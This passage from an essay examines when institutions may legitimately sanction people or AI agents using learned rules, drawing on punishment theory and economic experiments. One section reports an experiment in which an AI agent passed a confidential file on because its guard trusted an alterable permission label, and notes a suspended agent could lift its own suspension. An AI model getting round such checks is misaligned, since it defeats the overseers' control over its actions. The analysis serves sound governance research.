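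None of this supports letting a company use software to apply the rule, just as the fact that politicians often use ghostwriters for speeches is no reason to let a ghostwriter cast a politician's vote.

### The failings of human punishers

Another argument for learned rules compares them with the people they would replace:

1. Other things being equal, an authority should choose the way of sanctioning that wrongs the fewest people.
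2. Human punishers are often inconsistent and sometimes vindictive.
3. A well-tested rule could make fewer mistakes.
4. An authority should then prefer the tested rule.

The claim about people is well supported. *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?*, on the Leiden Law Blog, describes research showing that sentences differ between courts, between judges in the same court, and between similar cases before the same judge. Herrmann and colleagues also found antisocial punishment in every city they studied.

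*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao to compare computers with the way courts actually work, not with an ideal. It replies that we need to know what the ideal is before we can call a change an improvement. Consistency alone isn't enough, because, as *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* explains, a model that predicts sentences from past ones runs into serious trouble if the past sentences were wrong. The common-pool planner avoids this by learning from an objective instead of past punishments, but any fault in the objective affects every decision.

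The total number of mistakes can also hide how unevenly they fall on people. Suppose human supervisors wrongly suspend 5 of a platform's 100 couriers each month, more or less at random, while a learned rule wrongly suspends only 3. Over a year, that is 60 wrongful suspensions against 36. But the rule might pick the same three people every month, perhaps because they live in a hilly district and ride slowly. Each of them would be suspended twelve times, whereas under the supervisors only about two of the 100 couriers would be wrongly suspended more than twice. On the other hand, a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct than one caused by a supervisor's bad mood.

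A rule wouldn't have authority just because it made fewer mistakes on every measure, any more than the man with the camera does. If the argument works, it gives an existing authority a reason to adopt the rule, and might even give it a duty to do so if it knows its present methods wrong more people.

### Protecting people who cooperate

Refusing to sanction anyone also has victims:

1. Without sanctions, free riders can exhaust a shared resource.
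2. People who restrained themselves then lose what their restraint was meant to protect.
3. Those people have a claim to protection.
4. An institution may therefore sanction free riders.

Under the equal rule in Koster and colleagues' experiment, the pool almost always collapsed.

The fair play theory of punishment develops this argument further. It holds that people who break the law benefit from everyone else's self-restraint without practising it themselves, and that punishment takes away this unfair advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that this misdescribes crimes such as murder and rape, which are wrong because of what they do to the victim. But free riding on a common pool is a case of taking an unfair advantage, so the theory is most plausible here.

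The advantage is still hard to measure. In the worked round of the public goods game, where three players give 20 coins and one gives nothing, the free rider gains 12 coins by not giving but finishes 20 coins ahead of each of the others. Whichever figure is used, the theory would allow the institution to take back a limited sum but not to exclude the player permanently.

The argument also assumes that no gentler method would achieve the same aim. Anyone who justifies punishment by its consequences has to show this, but McKee and colleagues' planner kept cooperation high without ever making defectors earn less than cooperators on average.

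H.L.A. Hart separated the questions of why we should have a system of punishment at all, whom it may punish, and how severely. The need to protect a shared resource answers only the first. A planner with a single objective, such as total earnings, in effect uses that objective to answer all three. This invites the classic objection to purely consequentialist theories, that they would justify punishing an innocent person whenever doing so served the aim. Hart proposed pursuing good consequences within fixed limits that protect the innocent and rule out excessive penalties. A planner can also work within such limits, but only if people impose them.

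### Consent from people who have tried the rule

A private institution may be able to rely on its members' agreement, and experiments offer an unusual way to obtain it. People can play under a rule for a while before they decide whether to accept it. The philosopher Carlos Nino held that offenders consent to punishment by committing a crime when they know the consequences. Adapted to learned rules, the argument is:

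1. People who choose to act in a certain way, knowing what will follow, consent to the consequences.
2. People who have tried a rule know what will follow if they break it.
3. If they then stay and break it, they have consented to the sanction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three objections to Nino's view. It seems to permit any penalty, however cruel, as long as people know about it in advance. Most offenders don't know what punishment they face. And tacit consent should give way when someone explicitly refuses.

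A trial period partly answers the objection about knowledge. But a player who always cooperates may finish the trial without being excluded, and so learn little about what exclusion is like. If participants cannot read the policy, they learn from the trial only what it did in the situations that came up. And if the operator later retrains the policy, participants have not tried the new version.

Votes can't resolve the objection about refusal. When players chose between the vote-seeking planner and human referees, 62 percent voted for the planner and 38 percent didn't. A majority may be entitled to decide for everyone, but then the authority comes from the voting procedure, not from each person's consent.

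A person's agreement means more when they could reasonably have said no. The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could sit out any round, but a courier who needs a platform's work to pay the rent has a much worse alternative to accepting its terms. Some philosophers instead ask whether reasonable people would agree to a rule. That standard protects people who have no real choice and would rule out cruel penalties, but it makes the trial less important, since people can accept an unreasonable rule after trying it.

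Consent best justifies punishment in small groups whose members can read the rule and leave without losing much. It does little to justify punishment by a state or a dominant employer.

### One rule with two origins

In a hypothetical town, all the gardens draw on one reservoir. Any household that uses more than its weekly allowance gets no garden water for two weeks, then returns to its full allowance. In one version, the councillors write this rule themselves. In the other, a trained system searches through thousands of possible rules in simulation and produces the same rule, word for word, which the council then debates, votes for and publishes. In both versions, the same official reads the meters and closes the valves, and the same clerk hears complaints.

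A resident whose garden dries out under the searched rule seems to have no more cause for complaint than a resident under the written rule. In both cases, the council does the blaming, its officials act in the town's name, the clerk can correct mistakes, and everyone can say what the rule is. The councillors must be able to explain why they chose two weeks rather than one, but they would have to do the same if they had copied the rule from the next town.

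Suppose the council keeps the rule secret so that nobody can game it. It immediately loses its permission to punish, no matter who wrote the rule, because residents can't follow a rule they don't know, let alone agree to it. The council may be more tempted to hide a rule found by search, since people might exploit weaknesses that the simulation missed, but hiding it is no more or less wrong than hiding any other rule.

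Suppose instead that the search produces a neural network that closes valves, and the council publishes the file although nobody understands it. The council's vote no longer authorises the punishments, because the councillors can't say what they voted for. They could restore some of that authority by adding two limits: no household loses water for more than two weeks, and none loses any while it stays within its allowance. Residents would then know how to avoid losing water. But those who exceeded the allowance still couldn't tell why one household lost water for three days and another for fourteen, and the vote wouldn't have authorised that difference.

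Next, the council keeps the readable rule but signs a ten-year contract that bars it from suspending or repealing the rule. Constitutions are also hard to change, and we don't usually think that makes them illegitimate, but courts can normally interpret them and there is normally some procedure for amending them. If nobody can reopen the valve for a household whose meter was faulty, the council can no longer answer for mistakes, and its permission lapses even though the rule is public and clear. A rule that retrains itself every month raises the opposite problem, because the council voted on the first version. Its permission ends with the first change that goes beyond what it approved.

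Finally, suppose that software takes over from the official. If it only compares a meter reading with the allowance, it resembles a speed camera, and it can still be permitted as long as residents can reach someone with the power to overrule it. If it also judges whether a household's use was "wasteful", it makes decisions that the council never made. The objections about blame, acting in the public's name and answering for mistakes then apply again, even though the council enacted the rule properly. Enactment by a human institution can therefore make up for a rule's unusual origin, but not for a rule that nobody understands or for the absence of anyone responsible when the rule is applied.

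### When the members are AI agents

Some of these objections are weaker when the institution's members are AI agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Published rules set out in advance what moves an agent from one standing to another. One program checks the agents' logs and messages for breaches, and another imposes the sanctions. Agents can work their way back to full standing.

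Under the proposal, an agent's payoff is its ordinary payoff minus any sanction, so if the sanction exceeds the most any agent could gain by breaking the rule, no agent gains by breaking it alone. In the four-player coin game, any sanction above 12 coins would be enough if the institution detects every breach. Pierucci and colleagues rely entirely on formal sanctions because AI agents may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that also lead people to follow rules.

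The objection about blame weakens for the same reason. An agent that can't understand condemnation loses nothing if a sanction doesn't express it, and Hegel's complaint applies only to beings who are owed moral reasons. Good evidence that agents are owed such reasons would revive both objections. The objection about acting in the public's name also weakens, because a company needs no public authority to suspend its own agents. If agents from many firms share a marketplace, the firms can read the rules, negotiate over them and perhaps leave, so it is easier to argue that they consented than that couriers did.

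Someone still needs to answer for mistakes. Törnberg proposes that authority over agents should follow explicit rules, with recorded reasons and independent appeals. Humans should decide what the agents' institutions are for and which risks are acceptable, and they should be accountable to the people affected. Experiments can't replace human authority, because they can show whether a population of agents keeps to its objectives but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

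Törnberg runs a small institution of this kind, MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents. Its principle is that those who submit work must also help evaluate it. In the version of this idea that Törnberg describes, the people or organisations that operate the agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions, so an operator whose agents only submit papers eventually can't submit any more. The sanction for free riding therefore falls on the operator.

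Institutions for agents also need a reliable record of who has authorised what. Abdullah X tested this with an AI agent that held a confidential file belonging to one organisation. It was allowed to send the file to a second organisation only after approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive content. In some scenarios, an ordinary change to the file, such as a new label, also changed the permission shown on it. A software guard that relied on the displayed permission allowed the file to be sent in 22 of 96 such cases, while a guard that checked the original restriction, and whether anyone entitled to lift it had done so, allowed it in none.

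One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and newer models may behave differently. The guard would still be weak, because it took its authority from a record the agent could alter. A sanctioning system that looked up an agent's standing in a file the agent could edit would have the same flaw, since a suspended agent could lift its own suspension.

Suspending an agent may also harm the people who depend on it. If a recruitment site suspends the agent that someone uses to apply for jobs, that person misses the deadlines. They may never have seen the site's rules, and unlike the agent, they can understand an accusation and resent a false one. Even if the site owes the agent nothing, it needs the authority to impose that loss on the person using it.

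## When people accept being sanctioned by a machine

An institution's right to sanction people and their acceptance of it can each exist without the other. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority over them is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. This belief matters to institutions because people who hold it need less policing, but it can be mistaken. Suppose a delivery platform tells its couriers that a manager reviews every suspension, but the manager approves 400 an hour without opening a file. The couriers may accept their suspensions because they think someone looked at the facts. Their acceptance gives the platform no authority because it rests on a false belief.

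*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of an outcome, of the procedure that produced it, and of the structure behind both, including who sets the system's objectives. It argues that a transparent, user-friendly process can't make results legitimate if one group does badly under it for a long time. People who are sanctioned can usually see some of the procedure, but rarely who chose the objective or how other groups fared. Surveys of how fair a system feels will therefore tend to miss problems with either.

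### Fair treatment and obedience

In research that began with surveys of Chicago residents in the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people judge police and courts largely by how those authorities treat them, and less by whether they get the result they want. Four things matter most: a chance to tell their side (voice), decisions that follow rules and facts (neutrality), respect, and signs that the official is trying to do the right thing (trustworthy motives). Tyler argued that people are more willing to obey an authority they believe treats them this way.

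A machine seems neutral, but people can tell their side only if its operator gives them a way to do so. Trustworthy motives are harder to establish, because a trained network has no evident motives, and people may judge the operator's instead.

Researchers still dispute whether fair treatment causes obedience. Surveys show that the two go together, but police may be more polite to people who give them no trouble. People brought up to respect the law may also be more likely to obey it and to think well of those who enforce it. Experiments can separate these explanations by assigning procedures at random. The best experiments on sanctions let people vote on a penalty, which is only one way of giving them a say.

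### Voting for a sanction

Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, had 102 Swiss students play a public goods game once in groups of three. Each student had 20 points, and every point put in the shared account returned half a point to each member, so a student who gave nothing ended up 10 points better off than by giving all 20. A rule required everyone to give all 20. The mild penalty for giving less was 4 points, which left free riding profitable, and the severe penalty was 14. The experimenters imposed the rule on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted on it and said how much they would give under each result.

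| Penalty | Share of points given when experimenters set the penalty | When the group voted for it | When the group voted it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | – |
| Mild (4 points) | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe (14 points) | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The mild penalty had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but groups that adopted it by vote gave far more. Tyran and Feld think the vote worked as a signal. Students expected the other two members to give about a quarter of their points if neither supported the penalty, and about 95 percent if both did. Those who expected more from others also gave more themselves.

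The vote made almost no difference when the penalty was severe. People comply with a heavy enough sanction whether or not they accept it, so high compliance under a harsh planner is not evidence that anyone thinks the planner is legitimate.

Groups that vote for a penalty may also be more cooperative to begin with. Tyran and Feld found little sign of this, since supporters and opponents of the mild penalty gave similar amounts once it passed. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) addressed this more directly by having a computer overrule some votes at random.

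In the experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a game in pairs drawn from groups of four. Two players who both cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who both defected earned 40 each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 60 and the cooperator 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator, which would reduce the 60 to 48. Even with the fine, cooperating had a higher expected score only for a player who was at least about 94 percent sure that the partner would cooperate too. The computer then either counted the votes or ignored them and chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The players saw which it had done.

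| How the player voted | Cooperated in the next round when the vote introduced the fine | When the computer introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Both columns compare people who voted the same way and faced the same fine, so a difference in who supports fines can't explain the gap among supporters. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it, and would have raised it by 36 points if the computer had imposed it on the same mix of voters. They also concluded that what players learned from the result about others' votes did not account for the effect.

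At first, the vote made no difference to the people who had voted against the fine. They were also less likely than its supporters to cooperate under it, and so more likely to have to pay it. Some of them did cooperate more a few rounds later, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

In this experiment, software applied the fine, and people cooperated readily under a fine they had chosen. People can therefore accept automatic enforcement, at least when humans wrote the rule and everyone can state it in a sentence.

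Some groups will not vote for the sanctions they need. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had played an earlier game. The uncooperative groups contributed a lot when the researchers imposed monitoring and heavy punishments, but not when the groups could vote on the rules. If a designer insists on a vote, some groups may choose to let the shared pool collapse.

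### When a person sets the penalty

In these voting experiments, the size of the penalty was fixed in advance. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) instead gave a person the power to punish, in an experiment in Uganda. *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Marcin, Robalo and Tausch, 2016) reports that participants first played a public goods game and then either elected one member to punish the others or had one assigned at random. Groups with an elected punisher contributed more. However, voters had seen how each candidate played and may have picked people who were better at the job, so the higher contributions could reflect better punishing as well as greater legitimacy.

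Marcin and colleagues removed that possibility in an experiment in Bonn by holding a vote on whether to have a punisher at all, rather than on who it would be. Each group had three players and an observer. A player who kept 70 points instead of contributing them gained 28, and the observer could take away at most 27, at some personal cost. As in the Brown experiment, a computer ignored some of the votes. The observers chose their penalties after learning how the majority had voted and whether the vote had counted.

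Observers punished defectors much less when the vote had put them in place. In groups where most members wanted a punisher, observers spent an average of 1.30 deduction points per defector (out of a possible 9) when the vote counted, and 3.62 when the computer had overruled it and introduced punishment anyway. Each deduction point took 3 points from the defector. Marcin and colleagues attribute the difference to observers put in place by a vote expecting each deduction to change behaviour more, and it did have a slightly larger effect.

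The benefit for cooperation was small. Players were about 11 percentage points more likely to contribute in the first round when their vote had counted, but this difference was only marginally significant. Over all 20 rounds, neither contributions nor earnings differed reliably, though with only 23 groups in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. A mandate seems to have led to lighter punishment with similar cooperation.

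A learned policy won't become milder in the same way unless its training favors milder sanctions. If the simulated players in training imitate people under imposed rules, the policy may learn harsher sanctions than a group that had voted for it would need.

Impartiality matters too, and a machine might have an advantage there. Raihani and Bshary cite an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by local leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. A planner doesn't profit from fines, but its operator might, and couriers who know that the platform keeps the pay it withholds have a reason to distrust the software as well.

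### Choosing between a computer and a person

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let people who had broken a rule choose whether a computer or a human observer would punish them. In each of 20 rounds, four players had 200 points each, and the rule required them to give all their points to a shared project while a fifth person observed. Three versions of the experiment used different penalty schemes.

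| Penalty scheme | Computer | Human observer | Loss for a player who gave 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One published table | Applied the table | Applied the same table | 95 |
| Two published tables | Picked one at random, with equal chances | Chose one | 95 or 150 |
| No published penalty | Took an undisclosed number of points | Took an undisclosed number of points | Unknown beforehand |

Violators preferred the computer when their violation was large and they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. The two-table scheme may explain this. A player who gave 100 points would lose 122.5 on average by choosing the computer. Choosing the observer was better only if the player expected them to pick the mild table more than half the time. Someone who has kept a lot of money may reasonably expect an annoyed human to pick the severe one. If this explanation is right, violators were avoiding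 a person's anger and did not especially trust the machine, but the experiment did not isolate this explanation.

Players rated penalties from the two sources as about equally fair, except that when there were two tables, they thought a mild penalty fairer if a human had chosen it than if it came from the computer. An observer who picked the mild table could have picked the other, so the player could see the choice as mercy, while the computer's mildness was luck. This would explain why the difference appeared in only one scheme, since an observer with only one table couldn't show mercy, and players whose penalties were secret couldn't tell whether they had received any. However, players had chosen their punisher, so those who rated the computer may have differed from those who rated the observer.

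If people give credit only for leniency that someone chose, they may give a learned policy little credit for being lenient. The common-pool planner often made generous offers to players it let back in, but a player who could not see the alternatives could not know that an offer was generous.

People may prefer a machine to do the punishing because they are reluctant to do it themselves. In *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2023) let groups choose between punishing one another and leaving enforcement to a computer that followed a rule. When reports of what people had done were unreliable, this reluctance could tip the choice towards the computer, even though its information was just as bad. Delegating spared players from personally fining someone who might be innocent, but innocent people could still be fined. Support for an automated sanction can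 therefore come from people's discomfort with punishing others, which is a poor reason for those who are punished to accept it.

People who prefer a machine beforehand may also lose that preference once they see its decisions. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) had participants earn tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. Participants were then paired and chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens between them. They chose the algorithm about 63 percent of the time. The researchers had suspected that people would choose the algorithm to avoid bias, so in some sessions they let the human decision maker see which of two painters each participant preferred, a standard way to create mild favouritism. The share choosing the algorithm barely changed.

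Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, and those who had a choice of decision maker also rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. Inconsistency had a far larger effect, lowering fairness ratings by about 1.4 points. A decision was inconsistent if it followed no recognizable principle, for example if it redistributed what someone had earned through effort but not what they had won by luck. Participants often tolerated principles they did not share. The algorithm chose each type of redistribution separately at random, with probabilities based on a survey of 506 people. Twelve percent of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 5 percent of the human ones.

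Letting participants choose the decision maker did not make them more satisfied or make their results seem fairer to them. This is somewhat at odds with the voting experiments, although those measured cooperation and this one measured opinions. The results may also differ because participants here could choose who would decide but had no say over the rule.

Chugunova and Luhan cite a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where some workers got their lists of items to collect from a computer and others got them from a manager. Workers in the computer group thought their lists were fairer and picked almost 20 percent more efficiently. This result makes it hard to argue that people generally dislike being managed by machines, although assigning tasks is much less fraught than imposing penalties.

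### Robot judges and language models

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that nobody had listened.

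In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a human reviewer could close the fairness gap between human and AI decisions. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who made the final decision after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human eliminated the gap, even when the human gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

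The researchers call the danger "human-washing", because a nominal reviewer can make a flawed process look legitimate. The platform whose manager approves 400 suspensions an hour would probably do well in such a survey. The result is the clearest experimental evidence that people can see a process as legitimate when it lacks real safeguards, and it shows operators an easy way to appear legitimate without adding any. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated decisions they believed a human and an AI had made together about as fair as those they believed a human had made alone.

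The kind of dispute also matters. Watamura asked people in Japan about 46 legal disputes and found that they strongly preferred human adjudicators for disputes about personal relationships, which formed a separate group from institutional and procedural ones. A missed contribution to a common pool looks more like an institutional dispute, unless the members know one another.

The judgement can also matter more than who makes it. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two studies in which human or AI managers judged an employee's justified refusal to cooperate. Participants who saw one judgement accepted it about equally from either source. When they saw two that conflicted, they favoured the AI only if it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. People who welcome an AI's decision to clear someone may therefore still not be ready to accept its decision to condemn.

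Language models could in principle offer more of what Tyler's respondents valued, since they can respond to a person's explanation, but they may judge differently from human judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy influenced the human judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports the same pattern in other leading models, though in a second type of case sympathy didn't sway the human judges either.

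If the law treats sympathy as irrelevant, a neutral judge must ignore it. But if people think better of a punisher who chooses to be lenient, they may see a judge that never does so as less fair, even though it follows the rules more closely.

Language models are less reliable when they have to decide whom to punish. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents played a public goods game in which they could sanction one another. This option had raised final-round contributions among people by about twelve tokens, but it lowered contributions among the agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model, because they punished the wrong targets. Revenge can't explain this, since the punishment an agent received had almost no relation to the punishment it dealt out in the next round, and the models with the strongest pattern misdirected their punishment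 from the first round. People who trust a machine to punish because it lacks malice would therefore be trusting it for the wrong reason, since it can still punish the wrong targets.

People may also hold a machine to a stricter standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports experiments with 2,658 participants, who judged eight of eleven ways of dividing money less appropriate when a language model made the division on someone's behalf than when a person did. The eight included every division that left the model's side with more. A platform's planner always acts on the platform's behalf, so couriers might resent a deduction from it that they would tolerate from a supervisor.

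### Simple machines and small stakes

In the experiments with real payments, none of the machines that punished or redistributed used a learned policy. Locci and Massoni's computer read a table or in effect tossed a coin, Markussen and colleagues' followed a rule, and Chugunova and Luhan's made a weighted random draw. Players who could see both penalty tables knew the worst that could happen to them before they chose, while someone facing a neural network that cuts people off for reasons nobody can state knows much less. The closest evidence on learned policies is the common-pool study by Koster and colleagues, in which players rated the readable rule above the planner. It gives no reason to expect that people who accept a published table will also accept a learned policy.

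The losses were small too. In Locci and Massoni's experiment, a player who gave nothing could lose 195 points under the single published table, worth about €7, and only one of the 20 rounds counted for payment. A violator who would gamble a few euros on a coin toss might not gamble a month's wages. In the studies of robot courts, participants judged decisions about other people and had nothing to lose.

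A better test would borrow the random override from the Brown experiment. Groups would vote between a learned policy and a readable rule, and a computer would sometimes override the result at random. The researchers could independently vary whether players believe that a person or an AI system designed the rule, and whether a person or software applies it. They would need sanctions that last long enough to hurt, and they should report sanctioned players' views separately, because a high average fairness rating can hide the few who think the rule wronged them.

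## Proportionality: how heavy a learned sanction may be

An institution can punish too heavily even when it has the authority to punish and its members accept that authority. A council may fine a driver for blocking a bus stop, but it may not take the driver's house. Proportionality requires that a sanction be no heavier than the breach and the sanction's purpose can justify. People use the term for at least three different standards, and the same sanction can meet one and fail another.

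### Desert, economy and the legal test

In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch argues that a heavier sentence expresses more blame, so courts should give it for worse conduct, judged by the harm done or risked and by how culpable the offender was. Under this standard, called desert, only what the offender did counts. Suppose two people commit equally serious crimes and a court gives one a longer sentence because that person seems likelier to reoffend. The extra time may prevent a crime, but von Hirsch objects that it treats one offender as more to blame than the other for equally serious conduct.

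*Commensurability and Crime Prevention* sets out several parts of desert. Equally blameworthy people should receive equally severe penalties, worse conduct should receive heavier ones, with sensible gaps between them, and every penalty should bear a reasonable proportion to the offence. Ranking alone would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* points out that a scale of fines from $1 to $100, or of prison terms from 40 to 60 years, could rank every crime correctly. Yet a murderer would be fined only $100 on the first scale, and someone who littered would be jailed for 40 years on the second.

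Von Hirsch accepts that desert gives less guidance on how severe penalties should be overall than on how to rank them. A society has to fix a few penalties partly by convention and then place the others around them. He still argues for moderate levels, because a harsher scale appeals less to people's sense of right and wrong and works more as a bare threat. Philosophers also disagree about much of what "proportional" means. Berman (2020) lists disputes over what makes an offence serious, whether a penalty can be wrongly light as well as wrongly heavy, and whether we can judge a penalty without comparing it to others.

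In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham judges how heavy a penalty should be by what it will achieve, with little regard to blame. It has to outweigh the offender's profit, since a smaller one makes people suffer for nothing, and it should be no larger than its purpose requires. Bentham grants that someone who gives in to a strong temptation may be less wicked than someone who gives in to a weak one, but still wants the penalty to rise with the temptation, because otherwise it won't work.

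Human-rights lawyers use proportionality in a different sense, which von Hirsch describes this way: a measure is disproportionate if it uses very burdensome means for an end of little importance. Courts commonly divide this into three questions: whether the measure can achieve its aim (suitability), whether a less burdensome measure would work as well (necessity), and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the person who bears it (balance).

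Suppose a library finds that nothing less than a £50 fine gets popular books back on time. The fine is suitable and necessary, but a court might well think £50 too much for a few days' delay. Bentham could accept it if the delays did more harm than the fines. Von Hirsch would object if the same library charged only £10 for tearing out pages, which is a more serious offence.

### What it takes to deter

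Bentham's first rule can be written as a formula. If a breach gains someone *g*, and there is a chance *p* of a sanction that costs them *S*, breaking the rule doesn't pay on average when

*p* × *S* ≥ *g*

*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for AI agents and includes in *S* what an agent expects to lose from a later suspension. With a gain of 10, a 50 percent chance of losing 20 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 both satisfy the condition exactly, but the second needs far less monitoring.

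The economist Gary Becker (1974) pointed out in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, that catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about average gains and losses, society therefore loses least by making the chance of conviction almost zero and the penalty high enough to keep *p* × *S* the same. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge loss then deters them more than the average loss alone would.

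People with experience of the courts commonly say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's model this is true only of offenders who enjoy risk, which led Becker to think that real offenders do. For them, the best policy combines a real chance of conviction with a limited penalty. Another possible explanation, outside the model, is that people pay little attention to small chances. Under either explanation, catching few offenders and punishing them harshly may fail to deter, but it is cheap, so it still tempts whoever pays for enforcement. Becker suggests that pressure to keep police budgets low helps to explain why English-speaking countries took this approach in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A platform with a small monitoring team is under similar pressure.

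With an inaccurate monitor, as in the earlier worked example, deterrence requires a larger fine. If people who keep the rule face a chance *q* of a sanction anyway, breaking it only raises their risk from *q* to *p*, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *S* ≥ *g*

For a gain of 10, this makes the cheap scheme much worse.

| Chance that a breach leads to a sanction | Sanction needed without false alarms | Sanction needed if 0.5% of those who comply are also sanctioned | Average loss to someone who complies |
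|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |

A false-alarm rate of one in 200 barely raises the sanction needed to deter breaches when the institution detects half of them. When it detects only one in a hundred, the same rate doubles the sanction needed, and people who keep the rule lose as much on average as they would have gained by breaking it.

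Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), a reply to Becker, also notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime. Its main argument is about marginal deterrence, which means giving people who break a rule a reason not to commit a worse violation. If every offence carries the maximum penalty, the penalty can't be raised for worse ones, so a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Bentham had already stated the rule that punishment should give an offender a reason to refrain from each further part of the harm. In the common pool, a manager who permanently excluded anyone returning less than 71 percent would give a player who expected to return only 65 percent a reason to keep everything.

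### Why training tends to overshoot

A planner that learns from simulated games never sees the effects of a fine that no player incurs. In the public goods game with four players, free riding gains a player 12 coins. Suppose all the simulated players comply once the fine reaches 13 coins. A fine of 13 and a fine of 13,000 then produce identical games and identical scores, so training doesn't favor the smaller one. If the simulated players occasionally slip, the larger fine may even score better, because it might deter a few more of them. If the fines go back to the group, collecting them doesn't reduce the group's total.

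Training therefore won't keep fines as low as deterrence allows, as Bentham recommended, unless someone includes that aim in the objective. Otherwise, the first real player who miscounts their coins could be fined 13,000, an amount no simulated player ever paid.

Training does better on the legal test's question of suitability, because it selects sanctions that work, at least on simulated players. It can't show that a sanction is necessary, because it only compares the actions that the designers made available. The common-pool planner, for example, could withhold units but not send a warning. A total across players doesn't measure balance either, because it doesn't show how losses are divided.

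Learned sanctions satisfy desert least, because the planner is optimized for future outcomes and desert depends on past conduct. Von Hirsch objects to courts sentencing people on their predicted conduct, and a planner does the same thing when it gives units to whoever will probably send most of them back. Two players who gave the same amount can get different offers because one of them fits a pattern that usually ends in defection.

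Learned rules are not always harsh. The common-pool planner's exclusions were usually short, while the hand-written proportional rule was far more severe. Because an active player can help to refill the pool, long exclusions would have worked against the planner's objective. But this restraint depends on the sanctioned person being useful. A delivery platform with a queue of applicants loses little by dropping a courier for good, so training a planner on the platform's earnings would not discourage permanent exclusion in the same way.

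### An exclusion whose length depends on other people

Disproportion can also enter through a formula that people wrote and can read. In the one-line rule that Koster and colleagues derived from studying their planner, the weight on equal shares of a pool of *R* units is

*w* = (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup>

A player who sent back nothing receives nothing from the proportional part, so their next offer is *w* × *R*/4. That offer reaches one unit when the pool *R* is about 169 out of 200 (the solution of *R*<sup>23</sup> = 4 × 200<sup>22</sup>).

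Players could only send back whole units, so the game recorded a zero for anyone offered less than one unit. The rule then calculated their next offer from that zero, exactly as if they had refused to give.

Suppose four players each receive 50 units from a full pool and one of them sends nothing back. The other three send back the same share of their offers in that round and in every later one. Ignoring rounding of their contributions, the rule has these results:

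| Share the other three send back | Pool in the next round | Free rider's next offer | Rounds in which the free rider can't contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 50 | None |
| 90% | 189 | 13.6 | None |
| 80% | 168 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 75% | 157.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 70% | 147 | 0.04 | All of them |

The free rider does the same thing in every row, but it receives no sanction when its partners are completely generous and is permanently excluded when they keep slightly too much.

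Some of this difference is defensible, because von Hirsch counts harm as part of an offence's seriousness and the harm varies. If the other three players send back everything, the pool fills up without the fourth player's contribution. If they send back 70 percent, a matching contribution from the fourth would have left 196 units in the pool instead of 147. But the fourth player chose without knowing what the others would do. An excluded player makes no choices after the first round, so their later conduct can't explain why one exclusion lasts a round and another lasts until the game ends. In the bottom row, the three players who keep taking too much determine how long the fourth stays out.

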